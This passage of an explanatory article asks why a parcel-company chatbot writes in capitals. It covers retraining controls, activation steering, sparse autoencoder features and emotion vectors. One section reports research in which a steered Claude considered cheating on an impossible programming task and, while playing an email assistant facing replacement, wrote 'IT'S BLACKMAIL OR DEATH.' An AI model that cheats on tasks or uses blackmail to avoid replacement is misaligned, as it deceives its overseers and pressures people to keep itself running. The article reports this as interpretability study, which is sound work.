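| remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| swap the answers in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| swap the answers in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

The random changes are an essential control because swapping the preferred and rejected answers in random pairs lowered the rate by more than a third. Without them, the ranking would have seemed more effective than it was. Removing 12,000 random pairs, by contrast, raised the rate to 8.18%. Retrained models evidently differ by about a percentage point for reasons unrelated to the suspect examples, and asking one model more questions doesn't reduce that variation.

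Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to test only this behaviour, not the bold titles. The parcel company could run an equivalent test by fine-tuning once with the capitalised messages removed and once with the same number of other messages removed, ideally repeating each run several times.

A developer who suspects that a reward caused the capitals can first have the reward model score the same answers in capitals and in mixed case. The method that Sun and colleagues used to find Markdown features in reward models should also work for capitals. These tests could show that the reward favours capitals, but the developer would still need to retrain the model without the reward to test whether it caused the habit. OpenAI didn't report doing this in its audit of the goblins.

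### Steering a model towards capitals

Another way to study a style is to change the model's internal activity while it writes. Stolfo and colleagues gave four small open models the same requests with and without a format instruction, such as "all capital letters". At one layer, they recorded the hidden state h at the last token before the answer. They averaged the difference between the two versions and scaled it to length 1, which gave a direction u for the instruction. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of u at every token:

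h_new = h + (m − h · u) u

Here m is the average of h · u over requests with the instruction. After the change, h_new · u equals m, so the model's state along this direction is typical of requests for capitals.

In Phi-3, the tokens that the capitals direction made most likely included "FOR" and "AND". Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma 2 model wrote in the required letter case more often with steering alone than with a written instruction alone. Across all the format instructions, steering raised accuracy from about 10% to 30% when there was no written instruction, but clearly helped only two of the four models when there was one.

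Steering too strongly can spoil an answer. In one capitalised story about a film villain, Phi-3 repeated the same few sentences about her redemption. When Stolfo and colleagues tried to ban a word by adding the direction for "do not use this word", they often made the word more likely. Subtracting the direction for "use this word" worked better.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared this kind of averaged direction with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, using the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. The percentages are the share of answers in the required letter case:

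| Method | Capitals | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| no instruction or steering | 0% | 0% |
| written instruction | 70.1% | 80.0% |
| averaged direction | 65.5% | 95.6% |
| best single feature | 81.6% | 92.2% |

The feature that produced capitals had the label "rules and conditions in user agreements". This is only weak evidence that models learn capitals partly from contracts, because the features for lower case had labels about subjects such as audio, and Xie cautions that the labels aren't always accurate. The unrounded figures for capitals match a test of 87 prompts. If there were 87 prompts, the feature beat the written instruction by ten answers, or 1.8 standard errors, in a single run, which could be chance.

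Researchers still use letter case to test steering. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) includes it alongside JSON, a data format, and lists ten ways to word each request. Varying the wording helps separate the effect of the request from the effect of its wording.

Steering the parcel chatbot away from capitals might stop it using them, but wouldn't show whether the prompt or the fine-tuning caused them, because both could act through the same direction. Measuring h · u just before the answer in each of the four combinations of model and prompt would be more informative. A high value with the fine-tuned model and the colleague prompt would suggest that fine-tuning had left a tendency towards capitals, even if few answers showed it. Kwon and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they compared hidden states.

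### Capitals from an emotion vector

Steering with a direction unrelated to letter case can also produce capitals. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. The resulting "emotion vectors" describe patterns in the model and don't imply that it feels anything.

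In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers steered Claude away from "calm" during an impossible programming task. Claude wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and considered cheating, a reaction the paper describes as "capitalized outbursts". In another test, Claude played an email assistant about to be replaced and wrote whole sentences in capitals, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

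Sofroniew and colleagues observed that such visible signs increased as the steering got stronger. But they give examples without counting the answers in capitals, and most of the words in the examples are in ordinary case. The result therefore shows that reducing "calm" can lead to bursts of capitals, probably because people write that way when they panic. It doesn't explain why a chatbot would calmly give delivery times in capitals.

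Claude's style was also an unreliable sign of its internal state. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating about as much as steering away from "calm", but in one example it produced no visible emotion in Claude's writing. If the parcel chatbot's capitals came from something like panic, they should be more common when it struggles with a request, which the company could check.

### What an outside user can establish

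A customer with access only to the chat window can measure how often the chatbot uses capitals and check whether this depends on the conversation, the customer's letter case or the need for clarity. These tests can be enough to reject the claim that the chatbot chooses capitals whenever they would be clearer, but they can't show whether the capitals come from a hidden prompt or from fine-tuning.

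With API access to the same fine-tuned model, the customer could test it without the company's prompt. If it still wrote in capitals, the cause would probably be the weights, unless the provider adds instructions of its own. If the weights can be downloaded, outsiders can also steer the model and compare it with the base model, if the developer has released that too. To tell whether examples or ratings produced the habit, they would still need versions of the model saved between the training stages.

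They would also need the training data to trace the habit to particular examples and test the result by retraining. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive open models whose developers release both the data and the intermediate versions. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer can run these tests. If the company fine-tuned the model itself, its own files may contain some of the evidence.
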